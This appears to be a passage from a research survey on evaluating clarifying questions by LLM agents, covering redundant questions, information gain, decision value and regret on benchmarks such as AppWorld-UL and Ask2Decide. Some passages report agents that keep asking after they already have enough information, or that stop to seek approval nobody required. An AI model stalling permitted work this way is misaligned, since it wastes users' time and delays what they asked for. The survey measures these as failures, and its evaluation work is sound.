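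An agent can also take many turns because it asks one good question at a time. Li, Wu and Chang report that GPT5-Coder tends to put its questions into one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asks about the data type, waits for an answer, and only then asks about the sort order. HiL-Bench's matching rules penalize grouped questions, whereas ClarEval rewards them. But none of ClarEval's measures counts the questions within a turn, so an agent could ask twenty questions in its first message, eighteen of them redundant, and still get a perfect score.

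A more direct check is to compare each question with what the user has said. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays 44 users, who each put a web task into their own words. The researchers record which of the task's requirements each user raised. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. The rest were about something the user had already raised or something that wasn't a requirement of the task. LHAW also has labels for questions that repeat each other and questions whose answers are in the prompt.

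### What the agent could have looked up

In AskBench and ClarEval, only the simulated user has the missing details, so the model cannot find them without asking. Few studies test whether an agent could have found an answer in its environment, and even fewer test this for individual questions.

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to call "Alex from work". The user's contact list has two people named Alex, but only one has a work number, so asking which Alex to call is redundant. An agent that judges the request by its wording alone would see two possible people.

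Suri and colleagues' benchmark, ClarifyBench, includes 241 requests that contain everything the agent needs to use its tools, so the ideal number of questions is zero. A standard GPT-4o agent with a tool for asking questions asked 2.15 per task on these requests and 2.68 on ambiguous ones. Their own agent asked 1.08 and 1.39, respectively. Both agents asked about four-fifths as many questions on the clear requests as on the ambiguous ones. The counts cover whole conversations, in which the simulated user makes about two further requests, and don't show whether each answer was in the request or in the data.

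Suri and colleagues' agent lists the possible values for each of a tool's settings and removes those that the request or the data rule out. If the request mentions "Alex from work" and only one Alex fits, asking which Alex has no value. The agent also subtracts a penalty from a question's score for each time it has already asked about the same setting. In a trial on 70 samples of each type, this penalty cut questions by 18% on ambiguous requests and 27% on clear ones, while tool-call accuracy changed by less than 3%. This is good evidence that the dropped questions were redundant.

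*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite case, in which only the user has the answer. Its 516 tasks involve nine simulated apps, such as shopping, email and music. Each task comes with a list of facts that only the user knows, and the simulated user answers only questions about those facts. If the agent asks for a login code or asks how to use an app's functions, the simulated user normally replies, "Find it yourself using the APIs provided for you".

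To test whether an agent could find the answers in the apps, a GPT-5.5 agent was run with a simulated user who refused to tell it anything. It completed 12.8% of the tasks, compared with 78.1% when it had all the facts from the start. On tasks with underspecified requests, it completed 24.5% without answers. Lucky guesses could explain part of this higher rate, because some of these tasks offer only two choices, such as which of two workout notes to attach to an email.

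Chen and colleagues list the user's facts, but they don't assume that a question is redundant because it matches none of them. About 60% of the questions from their best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, matched a listed fact. The other 40% could include questions that the agent could have answered by opening an app and sensible questions that nobody had listed, so their main score requires an agent to ask every necessary question but doesn't penalize extra ones. Counting the "find it yourself" replies separately would give a rough measure of how often agents ask for things they can look up.

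*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what an agent could learn by looking. Its 100 tasks are built from real software commissions on Upwork, a freelancing site. An agent inspects a workspace of files and questions a simulated client until it is ready to start. The researchers then save everything it has learned and start two separate runs from that point. One writes the software, and the other answers about five questions per task about the client's requirements. The runs are separate so that these questions can't give hints to the one writing the software.

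Two models also did this without talking to the client. Talking to the client raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score on the requirement questions by 30 points to 72%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's by 38 points to 73%, so the models scored about 41% and 35% from the request and the workspace alone. Li and colleagues use the comparison to measure how much clarification helps, but it could also be used to label individual questions as necessary or unnecessary. If the run without a client gets a requirement right, the agent may not have needed to ask about it. But some of those right answers will be guesses, and a partly correct answer earns half a point.

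People can make a similar judgement by reading the record of a run. For *EgoUseBench*, reviewers checked whether the agent had seen enough to identify the right item without asking a question. The agent had seen enough in only three of 64 successful runs by three models. The reviewers did not assess what it could have seen by opening another page.

Another approach sorts questions by what the model needs to answer them. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) labels a question as lacking documents if a model fails when given the wrong documents, and as ambiguous if the model fails until it gets a clarification. An agent should search in the first case and ask in the second. But the ambiguous questions all come from AmbigQA, so a model may learn to recognize the source of a question instead of working out what is missing.

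### Why this is harder to score than repetition

A transcript is enough to show that an agent repeated a question, but to show that the agent could have found the answer itself, a scorer has to know which files, records and tools it could access, including those it never opened. The scorer also has to decide how much searching is reasonable. Opening the project folder for the sales report takes one step, but a note about the fiscal year might be in last year's report, in one of thousands of emails, or in a database that the agent has no permission to read.

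One way to test this would be to copy the agent's environment at the moment it asks and have a second agent look for the answer several times without access to the user. The second agent would have a step limit and would have to name the file containing the answer, to show that it hadn't guessed. If it found the data in one step every time, the question was clearly unnecessary. If it found the fiscal year in three of ten attempts after forty steps each, whether the question counted as necessary would depend on the step limit. The share of attempts that succeed and the number of steps they take would therefore be more informative than a yes-or-no label.

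*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a prompt that forbids questions about data the agent can get from its tools. Such a prompt can discourage redundant questions, but it doesn't measure them. An agent also often can't tell what its tools contain until it uses them. Inspecting the data also exposes real gaps, since Claude Opus 4.6 resolved far more of HiL-Bench's planted gaps when it could inspect the database.

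### What anyone would assume

Common knowledge can also make a question redundant. For example, an agent doesn't need to ask whether a quarterly total should cover all three months. LHAW's benign variants partly test this, because an agent that succeeds in all three runs without being given a fact did not need to ask for it. The test doesn't show whether the agent looked the fact up or assumed it.

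Defaults are riskier when they come from a system's settings instead of what people generally expect. In another of Suri and colleagues' examples, a user wants to text Maya about party supplies. Maya has a home number and a work number, with the work number marked as the default. The agent uses the work number without asking, although a message about a party should probably go to her home number.

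Common knowledge can also show that a question is necessary. In one AppWorld-UL task, the user orders kites and sleeping pads for a trip without giving a date. Anyone would assume that the items have to arrive before the trip begins, so the agent needs to ask when it starts.

### When a redundant question is still right

An agent may have a good reason to ask for something it could have looked up, because records can be out of date. If the accountants have corrected the sales figures since someone saved the file, the file is wrong. But a better question would be "Is the file from 3 May the final version?", which the agent can ask only after finding the file. Users can be wrong too. In one AppWorld-UL task, the user tells the agent to return the last 32 orders, but the account has fewer than 32. When the agent points this out, the user corrects the number to four.

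An agent can also take longer to find an answer than the user would take to give it. A sales manager may know in seconds which of 5,000 emails contains the regional figures. But comparing minutes alone understates the burden of asking, because a question takes the manager's time while a search takes mostly the agent's. Asking for something the agent could have found itself should be easiest to justify when the user is already in the conversation and the search is long or likely to fail.

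The last reason is consent. An agent may know exactly whom to email and still need the user's approval, which it can't find in a file. In one PersonaCUABench task, an older user hiring a freelancer wants to confirm a fixed price before anything is sent. The agent stopped before sending the offer. The automatic check counted this as a failure, but the simulated user rated it five out of five. Stops that the user had asked for made up 11% of the cases in which agents scored worse on a user's own wording than on the original instructions.

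An agent can also go wrong by always asking for approval. In AppWorld-UL, some users say when they want to be consulted. If one asks for a coffee maker within a price limit and the available products meet the conditions, the agent should buy one. If it asks for confirmation instead, the user replies that none was needed.

Unneeded questions can also make the agent perform worse. When Li, Cao and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its score on web actions with complete instructions fell from 58% to 47%, because the simulated user's answers added constraints that were not in the instructions. The size of the drop depends on how readily the simulated user invents constraints, and a real user might have just said "yes, go ahead".

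## How much did the answer tell the agent?

An agent may learn very little by asking a question that only the user can answer, because it may already be fairly sure of the reply. Information gain measures how much the agent learns. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits the idea to Lindley, who proposed it in 1956 as a way to choose between experiments. A clarifying question is like an experiment because the agent has to decide whether it is worth asking before knowing the answer.

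### Entropy and information gain

Suppose the agent preparing the sales report has settled everything except the quarter and the team, which could be the sales team or the leadership team. That leaves four readings, and the agent gives them these probabilities:

| | Sales team | Leadership team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal quarter | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Calendar quarter | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
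| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

Entropy, which IntentSim used to score requests, turns the probabilities into a single measure of uncertainty:

entropy = sum over all readings of probability × log₂(1 ÷ probability)

The logarithm is larger for less likely readings. It is 0 for a certain reading, 1 for a probability of 0.5 and 2 for a probability of 0.25. Here the entropy is 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.85 bits. Four equally likely readings would have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four readings.

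The information gain of a reply is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. If the user says "fiscal", the two calendar readings drop out and the other two have probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43. Their entropy is 0.99 bits, so the reply gained 0.86 bits. If the user says "calendar", the gain is 0.93 bits. These are realised gains, which depend on what the user said.

Before asking, the agent can only calculate the expected gain, which is the average of the gains from each possible reply, weighted by the reply's probability. For a question about the quarter, this is 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.93 = 0.88 bits. For the team, it is 0.97 bits, so by this measure the agent should ask about the team first.

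The realised gain can be negative even when the answer is valuable. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that a report is for the sales team, a 5% chance that it is for the leadership team and a 5% chance that it is for the investors. It asks whether the report is for the sales team, and the user says no. The leadership team and the investors are now equally likely, so the entropy rises from 0.57 bits to 1 bit. The realised gain is −0.43 bits, although the reply kept the report from going to the wrong people. Before the reply, the question's expected gain was 0.47 bits. Expected gain is therefore the fairer way to judge a decision to ask, since the agent could not have known the reply.

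### If the user may not know

These figures assume that the user always answers. If users instead reply "I don't know" two times in three, whichever reading is true, the expected gain falls to a third, because that reply leaves the probabilities unchanged. The table also includes a question about the chart colour, for an agent that considers blue and green equally likely and unrelated to the quarter or the team. The answer provides one bit of information, all of it about the colour.

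| Question | Expected gain if users always know | Expected gain if two in three don't know | Entropy of the replies if two in three don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 0.88 | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| Team | 0.97 | 0.32 | 1.24 |
| Chart colour | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.25 |

When users always know, the expected gain equals the entropy of the replies, because the only thing that makes a reply unpredictable is the agent's uncertainty about the reading. Several methods use this shortcut. But if users often don't know, the replies become harder to predict while the agent learns less from them. The full formula corrects for this:

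expected gain = entropy of the replies − average entropy of the replies for an agent that already knows the reading

For the team question, that is 1.24 − 0.92 = 0.32 bits.

The correction also gives low scores to irrelevant questions. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which a model has to identify a famous person. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is hard to predict, with an entropy of 0.89 bits. But it would be almost as hard to predict for someone who knew the person's identity (0.88 bits), so the question gains only 0.01 bits. Asking whether the person is European gains 0.80 bits, because the answer is just as uncertain beforehand but nearly certain once the person's identity is known.

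### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities are easiest to defend when the researcher can list everything the user might mean. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) had models identify one of the world's 40 most populous cities by asking up to 30 yes-or-no questions. One model answered the questions and another crossed off the cities that each answer ruled out. With 40 equally likely cities, the entropy starts at log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits, and each question's information gain is the amount the entropy falls after those cities are crossed off.

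The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B gained 0.78 bits per question when it could see which cities remained and 0.42 when it could not. A question that halves the list gains 1 bit. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning or the list, gained an average of 4.95 bits per game but won only 8% of its games. The answers had nearly identified the city, but the model usually failed to name it. Gains measured against an outside list therefore include information that the answers implied but the model may not have understood.

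Pedrozo and colleagues also collected the questions that the reasoning models considered and rejected, and calculated how much information each would have gained. When Qwen3-30B could see the list, its chosen question gained 0.77 bits on average and the best one it had considered gained 1.40. The model may have been right to reject some of these "best" questions. The expected gain of a yes-or-no question cannot be more than 1 bit, so an average of 1.40 must include lucky ones. For example, asking "Is it Tokyo?" at the start gains all 5.32 bits if the city is Tokyo, but its expected gain is only 0.17.

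For most requests, nobody has a list of everything the user might mean, so researchers have a model guess. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, do this as follows:

1. The model writes a set of solutions that fit everything the user has said so far, such as 20 animals in a guessing game.
2. It writes five candidate questions.
3. It answers every question once for each solution, as if that solution were the right one.
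4. It asks the user the question whose answers split the solutions most evenly.

Each solution counts equally. When Kobalczyk and colleagues weighted the solutions by the model's own probabilities instead, the model's guesses were clearly worse, which suggests that those probabilities were biased. But in the sales example, equal weights would give both the quarter and the team a gain of 1 bit, so the agent could not tell which to ask about first.

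The gain also depends on how the researchers collect the guesses, so two studies could report different gains for the same questions. Kobalczyk and colleagues scored the same 330 questions with different samples of animals. With ten animals per sample, the average score was 0.46 under a plain prompt and 0.57 when the prompt asked for a diverse and representative set. With 30 animals, the difference was small, at 0.58 and 0.60.

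An agent that uses the wrong probabilities will miscalculate the expected gain from a question. Suppose 95% of the people who send this request mean the fiscal quarter. An agent that knows this would expect to gain 0.29 bits by asking. An agent that believes the split is 70 to 30 would report 0.88 bits for the same question, so it would appear to ask the better question despite knowing less. An overconfident agent underestimates the gain. If it is 99% sure of the fiscal quarter when the true figure is 70%, it expects to gain only 0.08 bits and will probably not ask. To compare agents, an evaluator needs to score all their questions with the same probabilities, preferably ones based on what real users meant.

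Varied guesses, like the varied answers that Baan and colleagues sampled, may not reflect ambiguity. Kobalczyk and colleagues note that a model's guesses can also vary when a problem is clear but too hard for it, and a question can then score high even though the user has nothing to add.

A list of guesses can also leave out what the user wants. If the report is for the investors and the agent has considered only the sales and leadership teams, the calculation still gives 0.97 bits for the team question. The user would reply "neither", which rules out every reading on the list, and the formula is undefined in that case. The result also depends on how finely the agent divides the readings. Splitting "leadership" into "leadership" and "leadership plus the board" raises the entropy of the request, although the request is no less clear. For open-ended requests, a gain in bits is therefore mainly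 useful for comparing questions about the same request, using the same list.

### Problems with one right question

Researchers can avoid estimating probabilities by writing problems in which they know exactly what is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) does this with puzzles made of variables, rules that connect them, and known values for some of the variables. Each underspecified puzzle is missing one value, and asking for it removes all uncertainty about the answer, whatever that value is. In one planning problem, the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks depends on whether block d is on block b, so the model should ask about that. The model chooses from several questions, and in some planning problems the right choice is to ask nothing.

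The benchmark has four parts: logic puzzles, planning problems about moving blocks, school mathematics word problems, and similar mathematics problems written as equations. The best scores in early 2025 were 50% on logic, 47% on planning, 94% on word problems and 99% on equations. A simple search program that looked ten steps deep did much better on logic and planning, finding the right question in 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 94% of the planning problems.

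To test whether models failed because they could not solve the puzzles at all, Li, Kim and Wang looked only at the puzzles that a model could solve once it had the missing value. GPT-4o's score on planning rose from 24% to 33%, but its score on logic stayed at 27%. They conclude that being able to solve a problem is not enough to find the right question.

The planning results support this better than the logic results. The filter kept a logic puzzle if the model solved at least one of its completed versions, which a model could often do by guessing because the answers are yes or no. For Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, the filter kept 1,101 of the 1,150 logic puzzles, but the model chose the right question in only 0.1% of them. On planning, where guessing is much harder, the filter kept only 2,275 of 7,500 problems for GPT-4o, which still chose the wrong question in two-thirds of them.

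Newer models do far better when only one fact is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the puzzles to cases where the model needs several facts and has to ask for them one at a time. Its benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, records separately whether the model had enough information to determine the answer and whether it answered correctly. The table gives results for two models on logic puzzles.

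| Model | Missing facts | Had enough information | Answered correctly | Questions asked | Kept asking after it had enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 2.1 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 98% | 99% | 3.9 | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 96% | 97% | 4.7 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 95% | 97% | 1.3 | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 60% | 81% | 2.3 | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 41% | 68% | 2.8 | 27% |

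GPT-5 nearly always got the information it needed but usually kept asking questions afterwards. Gemini 3 Flash asked fewer needless questions but often stopped too early. When three facts were missing, it had enough information in only 41% of cases but answered correctly in 68%. Flipping a coin in the other 59% would have made it right in about 70% of cases overall, so its accuracy is a poor measure of how often it guessed.

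These scores are not directly comparable with those from QuestBench, because a model that can keep asking has several chances to find the right fact. The prompt also states that the given facts are insufficient, so the test does not measure whether models notice this. A test in which models had to name all the missing facts at once, choosing up to four, is a closer comparison. No model named exactly the right set in more than 40% of the puzzles with two missing facts, or in more than 20% of those with three.

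### Choosing questions by information gain

Outside such puzzles, a method has to estimate which question is best. Choudhury and colleagues tested their method, BED-LLM, on 20 Questions, with animals, celebrities and everyday things as targets. The model did not see a list of possible targets. Before each question, it wrote a varied set of guesses, threw out those that contradicted earlier answers, and treated the rest as equally likely. It then wrote several candidate questions and asked the one with the highest expected gain.

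The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the target by the end of the game, over 100 targets of each kind. In "prompt only", the model asks the question it thinks best. "Reply entropy only" leaves out the correction for replies that would be unpredictable anyway. "Unfiltered guesses" uses the full formula with the model's raw guesses.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
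| Prompt only | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Reply entropy only | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM with unfiltered guesses | 25% | 52% | 19% |

Choudhury and colleagues report an average improvement of 37 percentage points over prompting alone across all their tests. The correction for unpredictable replies mattered most for celebrities, perhaps because it is easy to ask a question about a famous person that nobody could answer with confidence.

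Filtering the guesses mattered even more. The unfiltered guesses clustered on a few possibilities and often contradicted what the model had already been told. When the formula used them, it did worse than prompting alone on both animals and things. So an agent that calculates information gain doesn't necessarily ask good questions.

The method also helped with recommending films after five multiple-choice questions, a task that has no natural list of answers. Each guess was a paragraph describing a user's taste. Reply entropy alone did not improve on prompting in this test, so the correction seems to matter even more when users' answers are hard to predict.

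Models that ask equally informative questions can differ in how often they find the right answer. Huang and colleagues also had models play 20 Questions, and measured the share of the remaining uncertainty that each question was expected to remove. This measure agreed reasonably well with human judgement. People who compared 200 pairs of questions preferred the higher-scoring one 76.5% of the time. On animals, places and food, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had almost the same average score, at 20.5% and 20.3%, but GPT-5 identified 54% of the targets and GPT-5-mini 42%. Gemini 3 Flash had a lower average score than either, at 17.7%, and identified 48%. When the researchers gave different models the same finished conversation, stronger models found the target more often, so some of the difference comes from how well a model uses the answers.

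### Measuring the change in what the agent does next

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a reply changes the agent's next action, without listing what the user might want. After the agent acts, the method calculates how probable that action was given the real reply, and how probable it would have been if the reply had read "No information found". The gain is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, averaged over the tokens in the action.

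Suppose the user says "fiscal" and the agent starts totalling sales from February. If the probability of that step is 0.95 with the reply and 0.70 without it, the gain is log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.70) = 0.44 bits. If the user says "calendar" and the agent starts from January, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.30 with and without the reply, the gain is 1.66 bits. If the reply doesn't change the probability of the next step, the gain is zero.

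Kong and colleagues use this as a bonus when they train agents. Training normally rewards an agent only if it completes the task, so an agent that asks the right question and then makes a mistake gets no credit for the question. The bonus counts most when all attempts at a task turn out about equally well, because the final results then reveal little about which attempt was better. On three sets of interactive tasks, including travel planning and writing code with a user, the trained agents did 14% to 16% better than agents trained with comparable methods without the bonus.

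They also prove that an agent can't succeed reliably without gaining a minimum amount of information. If a user has one of four equally likely intentions, an agent that identifies the right one 90% of the time must gain at least 1.37 of the 2 bits. The proof compares the agent's behaviour after the real reply with its average behaviour over all possible replies. The "No information found" message is only a stand-in for that average. The proof also doesn't show that gaining the information is enough to succeed.

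The measure has two weaknesses as a score for a single question. First, it counts any change in the agent's behaviour, even for the worse. If the user means the fiscal quarter but says "calendar" by mistake, the reply still scores the full 1.66 bits, even though it sends the agent to the wrong months. Second, the gain is averaged over the whole action, so an answer that changes one date scores much less when the agent's next step is a long piece of text than when it is short.

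### A bit counts the same whether or not it matters

In guessing games, identifying the target is the whole task, so every bit brings the model closer to success. In most other requests, some information doesn't help. In the sales example, asking about the colour has the highest expected gain (1.00 bits), ahead of the team (0.97) and the quarter (0.88). An agent that chose its questions by information gain would ask about the colour first, even though the user will accept either colour. Filtering the agent's guesses would not help, because blue and green really are equally likely.

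Subtracting a penalty for each question does not solve this either. Kobalczyk and colleagues include such a penalty in their formula, though they set it to the same value for every question in their experiments. The user can answer the colour question as quickly as the other two, so it would still rank first. The agent could leave the colour out of its list of readings, but only if it had worked out that the colour makes no difference to the user. It can't work that out from the bits, because they depend only on how likely each reading is, not on what happens if the agent picks the wrong one.

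## Did the answer change what the agent should do?

Decision value also depends on how much harm a wrong guess does. Suppose a sales report for the wrong quarter is useless, a loss of 1. If the report goes to the wrong team, the loss is 0.2 because someone has to forward it, and if a chart is in the wrong colour, the loss is 0. An agent that can't ask should act on the most likely reading of each detail, here the fiscal quarter, the sales team and either colour.

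| Question | Chance that the likeliest reading is wrong | Loss if it is wrong | Average loss without asking | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.88 bits |
| Team | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.97 bits |
| Chart colour | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 bits |

If the user knows the answers, asking removes the average loss, so the average loss column also gives each question's decision value. By this measure, the quarter question ranks first and the colour question last, the reverse of the ranking by bits.

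The general formula, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use in *Value of Information*, compares two best actions:

decision value = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

The first term averages over the answers the user might give. If a report for the right quarter scores 1 and one for the wrong quarter scores 0, the agent's expected score is 0.7 without asking and 1 after asking, a difference of 0.3. Seven times in ten, the user says "fiscal" and the agent does what it would have done anyway. All the value comes from the other three times, when the user says "calendar" and the agent switches to the right quarter. An evaluator who gave credit only when the answer changed what the agent did would dismiss a good question most of the time, so the expected value is the fairer measure here too.

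The losses of 1 and 0.2 are guesses, but the ranking doesn't need exact figures. The question about the quarter ranks above the one about the team as long as the loss from a wrong team is below 0.75, because 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. If the report contained figures that the wrong team must not see, the question about the team could easily come first. It would also come first if the agent were 95% sure of the fiscal quarter, since asking about the quarter would then reduce the loss by only 0.05 on average.

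A question is worth less when the agent has a safe alternative. The agent could put both the fiscal and the calendar figures in the report, which might lose 0.1 because readers have to work out which table they need. The best action without asking would then lose 0.1 instead of 0.3, so the question would be worth only 0.1.

People seem to weigh their options in a similar way. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, had 125 people choose replies to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" When participants couldn't tell what kind of drink the customer wanted, they tended to ask a clarifying question when the list was long and to read out the whole list when it was short. In a second experiment, participants imagined following an instruction, such as fetching a pot from a cabinet, and rated how likely they would be to ask first. Having two possible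 cabinets instead of one raised the rating by about 20 points on a 100-point scale. Making a mistake more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door, raised it by only four or five points.

### An early version for forum questions

The idea of valuing information by the decision it improves comes from 1960s decision theory. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied it to clarifying questions under the name "expected value of perfect information". They score a question by multiplying the usefulness of each possible answer by its probability and adding the results. In their example, someone posts on a forum asking for help with settings on Ubuntu. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the answer would probably help and the poster probably knows it. Asking for the make of the wifi card is worse because the answer probably wouldn't help.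 Asking whether the poster has one exact version is also worse because the answer would probably be "no", which rules out only that version.

Rao and Daumé trained their model on about 77,000 posts from three technical forums, each paired with a question from another user and the poster's answer. On 500 posts, the model ranked ten candidate questions that experts had also judged. Its first choice was a question that at least one expert had called the best 27.7% of the time, compared with 25.2% for a similar neural network without the formula and 17.5% for a random choice. When the researchers removed the question originally asked on the forum from each set of candidates, the neural models' results no longer differed significantly.

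The score has the form of a decision value, but its calculation doesn't include a decision. "Usefulness" is the model's estimate of how much an answer would complete the post, learned from questions and answers that appeared with real posts. Nobody checked whether an answer led to a better solution.

### Planning tasks that a solver can score

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Ask2Decide, a benchmark that does include the decision. Its 43 tasks are planning problems, such as routing vehicles or rostering nurses, for which a solver program can usually find the best possible plan. The solver can therefore calculate how much a missing fact matters.

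Each task involves an agent, an operator and a judge. The agent receives a short request and some records, such as distances and time windows. It can ask questions, write and run an optimization model, and submit plans. The operator is a person or a simulated user who knows facts about the day that are missing from the records. The judge checks every plan against the true situation and never shows the agent the result. In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 can return as late as 11:40, but the operator knows that it has to be back by 10:00.

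The operator can send at most 15 messages and answers only questions about specific objects, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" If it answered general questions, an agent could ask "Any other constraints?" and receive every fact at once. The test needs this restriction, but that general question would often be the best one to ask a real dispatcher. The agent knows that its first plan will count, and it can revise the plan up to twice if the operator rejects it.

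A plan that breaks a constraint has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the extra cost relative to the best plan, capped at 1:

loss = (cost of the plan − cost of the best plan) ÷ cost of the best plan

To value a hidden fact, Tang, Fan and colleagues consider an agent that doesn't know whether the fact holds and has to commit to a plan anyway. Every plan has one loss if the fact holds and another if it doesn't. The safest plan is the one whose larger loss is smallest, and that loss is the regret of not knowing the fact:

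regret = minimum over all plans of the larger of (loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not)

Suppose the shortest routes total 100 km according to the records, and 120 km if vehicle 1 has to return early. The 100 km plan misses the deadline if there is one, so its worst-case loss is 1. The 120 km plan works in both cases but wastes 20 km if there is no deadline, for a loss of 0.2. No plan that meets the deadline is shorter, so the regret is 0.2.

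Regret, unlike decision value, does not depend on probabilities. In the sales example, the quarter, the team and the colour have regrets of 1, 0.2 and 0, which ranks them in the same order as their decision values. But the quarter's regret would still be 1 if 99% of users meant the fiscal quarter, even though asking would then save only 0.01 on average. Researchers who use regret don't have to estimate what the agent should have believed, but they give a question about a remote possibility as much weight as one about an even chance.

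### Why a fact's value depends on the other facts

Ask2Decide calculates two regrets for each hidden fact, one for an agent that knows only the records and one for an agent that already knows every other hidden fact. Vehicle 1's deadline has a regret of 0.353 for the first agent, which could lose a lot by missing the deadline, and 0.007 for the second, which has a safe plan that loses less than 1%. A rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes shows the opposite pattern, with a regret of 0 for the first agent and 0.141 for the second.

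The sales report could produce both patterns. If the user has already said, "Leave it as a draft and I'll send it myself," the agent no longer needs to know which team should get it. The agent only needs to know whether the leadership team wants its figures in euros once it learns that the report is for that team.

The value of a question can therefore rise or fall during a conversation, which is a problem for agents that value questions one at a time. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) had models play a version of Battleship in which the player can ask yes-or-no questions before firing. In one of their methods, the player picks the question with the highest information gain, but asks it only if the answer should improve the next shot's chance of hitting by enough to justify the delay. This test of decision value led weaker models to spread their questions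 over the game instead of using them all at the start. But an agent that looks only one step ahead would not ask about something like the ride limit, because the answer has no value until the agent knows other facts.

Comparing the best possible result with and without a fact also doesn't show whether an agent needed to know it. In a task about blending candy, the records have outdated prices for two ingredients. The best possible profit is $2,800 at today's prices, but it would be $3,250 if the old price of glucose syrup still applied, and $5,110 if the old price of maltose did. The best blend is the same at both glucose prices, so asking for the new price can't recover any of the $450 difference, and the regret from not knowing it is 0. The new maltose price does change the best blend, but the regret is only 0.093 because most of the 45% fall in profit was unavoidable.

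Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, prove a similar point for a model that writes instructions for another model and can first test what kind of model will read them. Knowing the reader has no value if the same wording is best for every reader. In their experiments, choosing tests by decision value worked better than choosing them by information gain at the same cost. But the benefit was tiny: the writing model ran a test in 18.2% of cases, which lowered the share of misread instructions from 3.84% to 3.79%. One likely reason is that most of the improvement from rewriting came from a repair that helped every reader.

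### Facts that only sound important

An agent could uncover many useful facts by asking about everything. To detect this, Tang, Fan and colleagues pair some of the facts that matter with twins. A twin has the same form but concerns another object, and has a regret of 0 both on its own and alongside the other facts. For example, the twin of vehicle 1's deadline is a requirement that vehicle 2 be back by 10:40. It sounds just as important, but the best plan is the same with or without it.

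Of the 235 hidden facts in the benchmark, 131 matter to an agent that knows all the others, and 95 are twins. An agent that asks about every vehicle should uncover both kinds at about the same rate, while one that works out what its plan depends on should uncover more of the facts that matter. HiL-Bench can't make this distinction, because its simulated user replies "irrelevant question" both to questions about harmless details and to off-topic questions.

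However, a twin is harmless only because of what the answer turned out to be. If vehicle 2 had been due back before 10:40, its deadline might have changed the plan, so asking about it could have been reasonable.

An agent can partly predict which answers will matter. If it solves the ride problem using the records alone, it can find a best plan in which vehicle 1 is still out at 10:00 and vehicle 2 is back by 10:40, which suggests asking about vehicle 1 first. Tang, Fan and colleagues propose an agent that uses the solver to rank its questions, but they haven't tested one, so it is unclear how well even an ideal agent could separate the twins from the facts that matter.

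### What four agents found out

Tang, Fan and colleagues ran four models on all 43 tasks, once with every hidden fact in the instructions and once with the facts available only from a simulated operator. The table shows average losses and the share of facts the operator revealed before the agent's first plan.

| Model | Loss when told everything | Loss of first plan when it has to ask | Unworkable first plans | Loss of final plan | Questions per task | Facts that matter uncovered | Twins uncovered |
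|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.03 | 0.60 | 58% | 0.42 | 8.2 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.06 | 0.80 | 79% | 0.45 | 3.9 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.26 | 0.82 | 81% | 0.45 | 5.9 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.17 | 0.98 | 98% | 0.62 | 0.6 | 3% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four models, nearly always finds a good plan when it has all the facts. When it has to ask for them, its loss rises from 0.03 to 0.60, and most of its first plans can't work. For every model, missing facts account for more of the loss than difficulty with planning does.

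The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. The operator volunteered some of those facts, but the gap between the two kinds is still only 5 to 12 percentage points when counting only facts the models asked about. Each model attempted each task only once, and the 95% intervals for GPT-6.1 Sol's two rates overlap (42% to 63% for facts that mattered and 30% to 53% for twins). So the models showed at most a weak preference for facts that mattered.

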